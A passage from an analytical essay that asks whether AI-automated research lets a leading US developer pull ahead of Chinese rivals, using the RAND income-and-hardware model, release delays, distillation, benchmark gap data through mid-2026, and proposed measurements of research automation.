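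If both sides use the leader's best model, better AI multiplies their research effort by the same factor. The follower still does less research because it has fewer chips, but the feedback no longer adds to the leader's advantage. The algorithmic ratio returns to k^r, its value when AI does no research. For a fivefold hardware lead, a return of one and a research response of 0.5, the ceiling on this ratio falls from 25 to 5, and the gap falls from 31 index points to 21. The ratio stays at k^r even if loop strength is above one, because any explosive acceleration in the leader's research would also occur in the follower's.

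The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use. If it releases each model after a delay of τ years, the ceiling on the algorithmic ratio becomes

k^r × G^(rsτ)

where G is the factor by which the leader's algorithms improve each year. At threefold yearly progress and with r and s as before, a three-month delay raises the ratio from 5 to only 5.7, and a one-year delay raises it to 8.7. If algorithms improve 30-fold a year, three months' delay raises it to 7.6. After a year's delay, the released model would be so outdated that the follower would do better with its own, and the ceiling would return to 25.

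A delay of a few months matters little now but could matter much more once research has accelerated. In an early example of restricted access, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. A release limited to some customers can also leave the follower without access, unless it gets in through a reseller.

Renting research labour also requires the follower to send unpublished code and ideas to a competitor's servers, and the competitor can close the follower's accounts at any time. Running thousands of research agents for months could be harder to hide than collecting training examples, although both generate a lot of traffic. Published Chinese models are a safer but less capable alternative.

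### RAND's model of income and hardware

Even if technology leaks, a leader can get further ahead by earning more and buying more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this possibility for two economic blocs in a world where AI can replace all human labour. In the model, the blocs' hardware ratio can change, and the main outcome is the ratio of their incomes.

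The model follows three gaps, each measured as a logarithm: *x* for the quality of AI technology, *z* for how widely each bloc uses it, and *h* for hardware. With some symbols changed to avoid confusion with Jones's equation, the gaps change at these rates:

dx/dt = p₁x + b × min(z, h)

dz/dt = p₂z + qx − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = p₃h + μy

Each equation also has a term for the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. The coefficients p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the rates at which each gap closes by itself if negative, or widens by itself if positive. The coefficient b measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and q measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. τ measures how strongly scarce hardware holds back use, and μ measures how much the hardware lead grows with extra income. The income gap, *y*, equals *x* + *z* when capital adjusts quickly and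 hardware is plentiful.

The coefficient p₁ combines the forces the previous sections treated separately. In the leakage equation, the corresponding quantity is γ(λs − β) − d. If diffusion outweighs self-reinforcement, p₁ is negative and a technology gap closes when nothing else sustains it. Sytsma's example value for p₁ is −0.14, which halves the gap in about five years. He bases his central estimate of diffusion on a standard assumption, drawn from studies of ordinary business research, that research loses 15% of its value each year. AI companies probably copy one another much faster.

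In the model, the gaps can keep growing even when p₁ is negative, because deployment may generate data that improve the technology, which then encourages more deployment. If hardware is plentiful and p₁ and p₂ are both negative, the gaps keep growing when bq exceeds p₁p₂. If both gaps would otherwise close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the threshold for bq is 0.04, so b and q of just over 0.2 each are enough. If hardware is scarce, the leader can reinvest its higher income in chips, use AI more widely and learn more from it. Export controls could strengthen this feedback by making it harder for the follower to buy hardware.

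### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. About 79% of the runs diverged, and 51% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. The share reaching that gap ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slowly adjusting capital to 62% with a 24-month head start and quickly adjusting capital.

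These percentages mostly reflect the choice of inputs. Sytsma drew p₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap reinforced itself by assumption in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those, 1,942 reached a hundredfold income gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, nearly all of them through reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for b and q have no empirical precedent. The simulations therefore show that a lead can grow through income alone, but not how likely that is.

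The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma calculates it from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research and assumptions about how much of the speed-up would stay with the leader. The result is a growth rate for the ratio between the two technologies, but the model applies it to the logarithm of that ratio, which makes the ratio itself grow faster and faster. Starting from a 1.65-fold lead, steady growth at a rate of 0.5 would produce a 245-fold lead after ten years, whereas the model's equation with p₁ at 0.5 produces a number with 33 digits.

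Sytsma also notes that if catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens, the gap in the model becomes very large but doesn't grow without limit. Suppose self-reinforcement widens the log technology gap *x* by 0.2*x* a year and catch-up closes it by 0.05*x*². Starting near parity, the gap grows until *x* reaches 4, which is a 55-fold ratio. This kind of catch-up is plausible because a follower that is far behind has more reason to copy and can copy older, better-known methods.

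In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that runs with self-reinforcing technology typically took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, although some took only three. Runs driven by deployment and investment took about 14.5 years. A follower would therefore usually have longer to respond when deployment and investment drive the gap.

Sytsma tested two responses by the follower, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's technology and makes adding hardware harder. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and use its AI. The table gives the share of runs in which the strongest version of each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

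| Response | Self-reinforcing technology | Growth through deployment and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Full-stack denial may do badly against self-reinforcing technology largely because the test limits how much it can lower p₁. The strongest version lowers p₁ by 0.06, which makes p₁ negative in only about 12% of cases if it starts somewhere between 0 and 0.5. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from improving its own research would do better. Sytsma finds that acting earlier also helps, with strong denial preventing about a quarter of these outcomes when the follower applies it early. None of this directly tests American export controls, because in these simulations the follower obstructs the leader.

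### Will automated research be easier to keep secret?

As agents do more of the research, fewer people may need to know how a laboratory's best methods work. An agent can't take a job at a competitor or mention an unpublished result at a conference. The AI Futures Project warns that very strict security would slow human research, since many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without their phones. Such security would slow research less if the company could continue with a small staff and thousands of agents.

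Laboratories already guard their results closely. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training rival models without making them worse for ordinary customers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of distilling a model. Astral Codex Ten says safety laws can also help protect a lead, citing a California law that requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights.

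If measures like these lengthened the half-life of an algorithmic lead from six months to two years, the gap in the earlier example would grow from 14 points to 21, with no change in hardware or in how much research AI does.

A company that sells AI can't keep all its advances to itself. Customers pay for its strongest models, and it uses the revenue to buy chips for research. If it withholds a model, rivals can't distill it, but the company loses some of this revenue. Competition increases this loss, because customers can switch to a rival that releases sooner. A government project or a company with other sources of money could withhold its models for longer.

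Automating AI research would also make stolen model weights more useful to a follower. Today, much of a laboratory's knowledge is spread across its staff, so a follower that obtains a model's weights still lacks the people who know how to build the next one. If the model itself can do that work, a single theft could transfer much of the leader's newest research ability, provided the follower has enough chips to run the model.

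## What signs would the mechanism leave, and do the data show them?

If a lead compounds, the leader's progress speeds up, the gap in index points grows, and the follower stays roughly the same number of months behind. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, US and Chinese models came close to this pattern. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index widened by about 3 points while the lag hardly changed. One Chinese release in July 2026 then reversed that increase. Throughout, the gap stayed far below the 21 points that the two-developer model gives for a leader that has five times the follower's hardware and shares none of its discoveries.

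### What each explanation predicts

Points and months respond differently to the possible causes of a changing gap, so an observer who tracks both can rule some causes out.

| Explanation | Gap in index points | Time lag | Pattern across developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's research loop compounds | grows | roughly steady | Those that use AI most in research rise above their own trend without extra compute |
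| Everyone gets the same AI tools | roughly steady | shrinks | All speed up together |
| Leakage gets faster | shrinks | shrinks | Followers improve soon after each leading release |
| The compute ratio rises | grows | grows | Gains follow the chips |
| Hardware grows more slowly on both sides | roughly steady | grows | All slow down together |

Measuring the gap in points and months isn't enough to identify the loop, because any acceleration in progress, whatever its source, widens the gap in points even when the lag in months is constant. The gap between two developers that recently stopped sharing algorithms also grows in both points and months until the lag settles, which looks like a rising compute ratio. Comparing developers is therefore the more informative test.

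### The record since 2024

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That analysis ends in December 2025, so the next table extends the comparison to early August 2026 using Epoch AI's later scores for each major model. For each day, it compares the best model each country had released by then. The lag is the age of the first American model to score at least as high as the best Chinese one.

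| Period | Average gap, in index points | Average lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Second half of 2024 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| First half of 2025 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 16 July to 2 August 2026 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Until early 2025, Chinese developers were catching up by both measures, as they would if leakage were the stronger effect. The year-long lag in early 2024 overstates how far behind they were in capability. American models had barely improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a model could be a year behind but only 8 points worse.

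Only the two middle periods, from mid-2025 to mid-2026, resemble compounding. But American progress was uneven. The best score rose only 3 points between April and October 2025, then almost 9 between mid-November and late April. After such a burst, whatever its cause, the gap in points would have widened even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. Each leading model's score also has a 90% interval 4 to 6 points wide, so a 3-point change is within the uncertainty.

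The lag also depends on the version of the index. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the smallest lag at four months. On the later scores, DeepSeek's R1 was briefly about one month behind, because the first American model to beat it was OpenAI's full o1, released five weeks earlier.

A related comparison shows a slight widening. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, up from three months in an October 2025 analysis. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The measured lag is probably shorter because it is taken on the day a follower catches up, which leaves out the wait until its next release.

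### Has the gap closed?

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that the US and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the numbers behind this. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%.

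The 2.7% figure means little because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink it to about 1.6% without any change in the models. A 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for a 300-point lead. So the gap did narrow on this measure, but Arena ratings reflect which answers users prefer, and ordinary users may not notice which of two models is better at research mathematics.

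In the same month, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 10 points, wider than at any time in 2025. Epoch AI's table has no score for Dola-Seed 2.0, so the true gap may have been smaller. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, and only the Epoch index tests the difficult tasks where a research lead would show first.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, divided opinion in the same way. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded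 that China had caught up.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and thought its benchmark results overstated its ability. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If progress has sped up, a four-month lag can mean a larger capability gap in 2026 than in 2024. The index partly supports this, since K3 trailed the best American model by 5 points on its release, while R1 trailed by 3 in January 2025.

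### Why the lag is shorter than the model predicts

The two-developer model gives a lag of 16 months for a fivefold hardware lead, 3.3-fold annual hardware growth and no leakage. The observed lag is less than half that. One explanation is that the two sides share most of their algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year and reach both sides at once, the same hardware lead gives a lag of a little over eight months.

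Another is that the ratio between the leading projects is much smaller than the ratio between the countries. A ratio of 2 with complete secrecy gives a lag of seven months, and a ratio of just under 4 with complete sharing gives the same lag and nearly the same gap in points. An observer therefore can't work out how much leaks from the lag alone.

Comparing training compute is a rough way to choose between them. According to Epoch AI's earlier table, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. If the two had equally good algorithms, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use would put them about 18 points apart, but the table shows a gap of 5. By this estimate, Moonshot got about seven times as much out of each unit of training compute as OpenAI did.

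Moonshot's own research is unlikely to have been that far ahead. Distillation is a more plausible explanation, since a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of another developer's compute. Tuning a model to the benchmarks would have a similar effect. Epoch AI describes the GPT-5 figure as speculative, but even if it were three times too high, the expected gap would be about 11 points, twice the observed one. This favours leakage over a small project ratio as the main reason for the short lag.

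It also makes a large secret lead unlikely. A gap of 9 points, the average for the first half of 2026, corresponds to an effective-compute ratio of about 4, which is less than the national hardware ratio alone. Either American developers' better algorithms had not yet much improved the models they released, or Chinese developers were copying fast enough to offset the advantage.

### Before and after coding agents

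AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, the month before the company released Claude Code, and more than 80% by May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If this automation strengthened the research loop, progress should have sped up over that period.

Progress in AI capabilities may have accelerated. A straight line through the record-setting models from September 2024 to October 2025 rises by about 13 points a year, and one through those from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by about 17. The second line is 1.4 times as steep, which matches METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration when it included models from all developers. But the second line is based on six models, and Epoch AI describes the whole period since September 2024 with a single line rising 14 points a year.

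A larger acceleration came before coding agents. Epoch AI found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new training method may therefore have nearly doubled the pace without much automated research, and another could do the same.

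Comparing developers should help, because such methods spread to all of them. The next table shows how much each developer's best released score rose over two nine-month periods.

| Developer | January to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| OpenAI | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Best Chinese model | 11.9 | 8.6 |

On its face, this is what the compounding argument predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI, which report heavy use of AI in their research, sped up. Google DeepMind did not speed up, which fits the steady internal index it reported in October. Chinese developers slowed down.

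But release dates account for a good part of the pattern. Kimi K3 came out about two weeks after the second period ended, and including it raises the Chinese gain from 8.6 to 12.3 points. The only Gemini models Google released between March and July 2026 came from its smaller Flash line, so Google's best score hardly reflects what it could build. Anthropic's gain in the first period includes the jump from its first reasoning model, a jump OpenAI had already made in 2024. Without it, Anthropic's acceleration would look larger.

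Whether Chinese progress appears to have accelerated depends on where the first trend line starts. A line through the record-setting Chinese models from January to September 2025 rises by 8 points a year, and one from November 2025 to July 2026 rises by 15, which suggests that both countries sped up together. If the first line starts in September 2024 instead, before R1, it rises by 16 points a year and there is no acceleration.

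Extra compute is harder to rule out. Anthropic went from 3 points behind OpenAI to slightly ahead between October 2025 and June 2026, but its spending on compute was also growing faster. METR was confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but much of its evidence is redacted.

### What could hide or imitate compounding

A change in the compute ratio could explain the whole widening in early 2026. If both sides have the same algorithms, a rise of about two-thirds in the ratio of their training compute widens the gap by 3 points. Nobody knows the leading Chinese projects' compute well enough to exclude such a rise. H200 sales and the November rule on rented compute could move the ratio in opposite directions.

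Distillation can hide compounding by lifting the follower's scores, probably some much more than others. A follower that learns from a rival's outputs should do best where those outputs are plentiful and easy to imitate. K3 ranked first on a test of front-end code, the part of a website that users see, with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports that K3 answered only about 39% of problems correctly on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. If the gap grew on unfamiliar problems while it shrank on common ones, that would suggest that copying was hiding a growing lead in research. One model's results are too few to establish that.

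Benchmarks also hide gaps once they become too easy. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. The index lessens this problem but still needs enough tasks that the newest models fail. It also reduces the uneven abilities of a model like K3 to a single number.

The strongest models may not be public. Developers use new systems internally first, so research could speed up for months before outsiders saw the result. If American developers hold back a finished model for three months and Chinese developers for one, the true lag is two months longer than public releases suggest. At 14 points of progress a year, that adds 2 or 3 points to the gap. If the rate of progress doubles, it adds twice as much, so outsiders would find compounding hardest to detect when it was strongest.

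The scores above also stop before GPT-6 and the newest Gemini models, so they can't show whether the American lead has recovered since K3.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

The most useful number to know is the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs instead would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how the efficiency rate interacts with the other inputs.

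In his model, the return exceeds one only if efficiency improves faster than laboratory staff grow, and staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. His estimate of efficiency growth, based on the price of running open models, is above that threshold at 3.2-fold a year, but its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the staff data start in late 2022.

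Observers need the efficiency rates of both developers to tell whether the leader is pulling away. Even a precise rate for one developer would not be enough. Tadepalli's model has only one developer, and it assumes no leakage and no shortage of compute for experiments.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen measures, including how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a fixed score. They recommend separate figures for training and running models. The cost of measuring this depends on whether a company can use existing models or must train new ones. Cunningham and colleagues also want models trained with old and new methods at several sizes. This would cost more, but it would distinguish progress that needs growing hardware from progress that doesn't.

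A company could much more easily disclose how it divides its research budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that laboratories spend on running AI models for research, and this share directly affects the strength of the loop. In their framework, one more index point increases research effort by this share multiplied by the extra AI labour that the point is worth. Older estimates imply that one point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of a model.

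At those values, each point would raise research effort by 15%, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, only if running AI models took between half and all of the research budget. If the share is 10%, each point adds only 1.5 to 3%, well below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues derive from Anthropic's staff survey. The formula assumes that laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, and the value of a point combines two studies of different models and tasks. Even so, the share would be good evidence against a strong loop if it stayed small, and a warning if it rose quickly towards half.

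Chan and colleagues would also track how a company divides its compute between uses and what share of its total research spending goes to compute. A rising share of spending can mean that machines are replacing researchers, or just that the company bought more chips. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together.

Randomised trials could measure the gain per point directly. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, though recruiting skilled participants is expensive and results from different years are hard to compare. A laboratory could instead assign its staff at random to an older or a newer model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are five index points apart, so researchers with the newer model would get through twice as much research if the gain is 15% per point, and about 1.5 times as much if it is 9%. Everyone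 would still have an AI assistant, so the trial would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second experiment.

| Measurement | Evidence for compounding | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute, by use, on both sides | The leader's efficiency gains speed up while its compute stays on trend | The speed-up disappears after a correction for extra compute |
| Efficiency gains at several scales | New methods help small models about as much as large ones, and keep coming faster | New methods help mainly at large scale, so hardware explains the widening |
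| Research productivity per index point | 15% or more, and not falling | Well below 15%, with no upward trend |
| Randomised trials inside laboratories | A newer model greatly increases completed research | It speeds up coding but hardly changes research output |
| Ratio of the two sides' algorithmic efficiency | Grows from year to year at a fixed compute ratio | Stays level, or closes within months |

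Some of this reporting has begun. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published figures on productivity, on AI's role in development and on the resources it uses. OpenAI has published similar ones, including how fast its experiments run and how often people have to step in. Neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits.

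Researchers could soon test for this mechanism. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that work matters to progress, Anthropic's models from late 2026 onwards should exceed their old trend by more than Google's models exceed theirs, after a correction for compute. If they don't, either the automated work was not very valuable or something else was limiting research.

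Commercial secrecy limits what companies will publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry totals. Such totals would help show whether AI research is accelerating, but they couldn't be used to measure one company's lead over another because they combine the companies' figures.

The data missing from that comparison is mostly for American models. Epoch AI's earlier table lists training compute for several DeepSeek models, with the figures marked "confident". Its figure for GPT-5 is marked "speculative", and it has no figures for most Claude and Gemini models.
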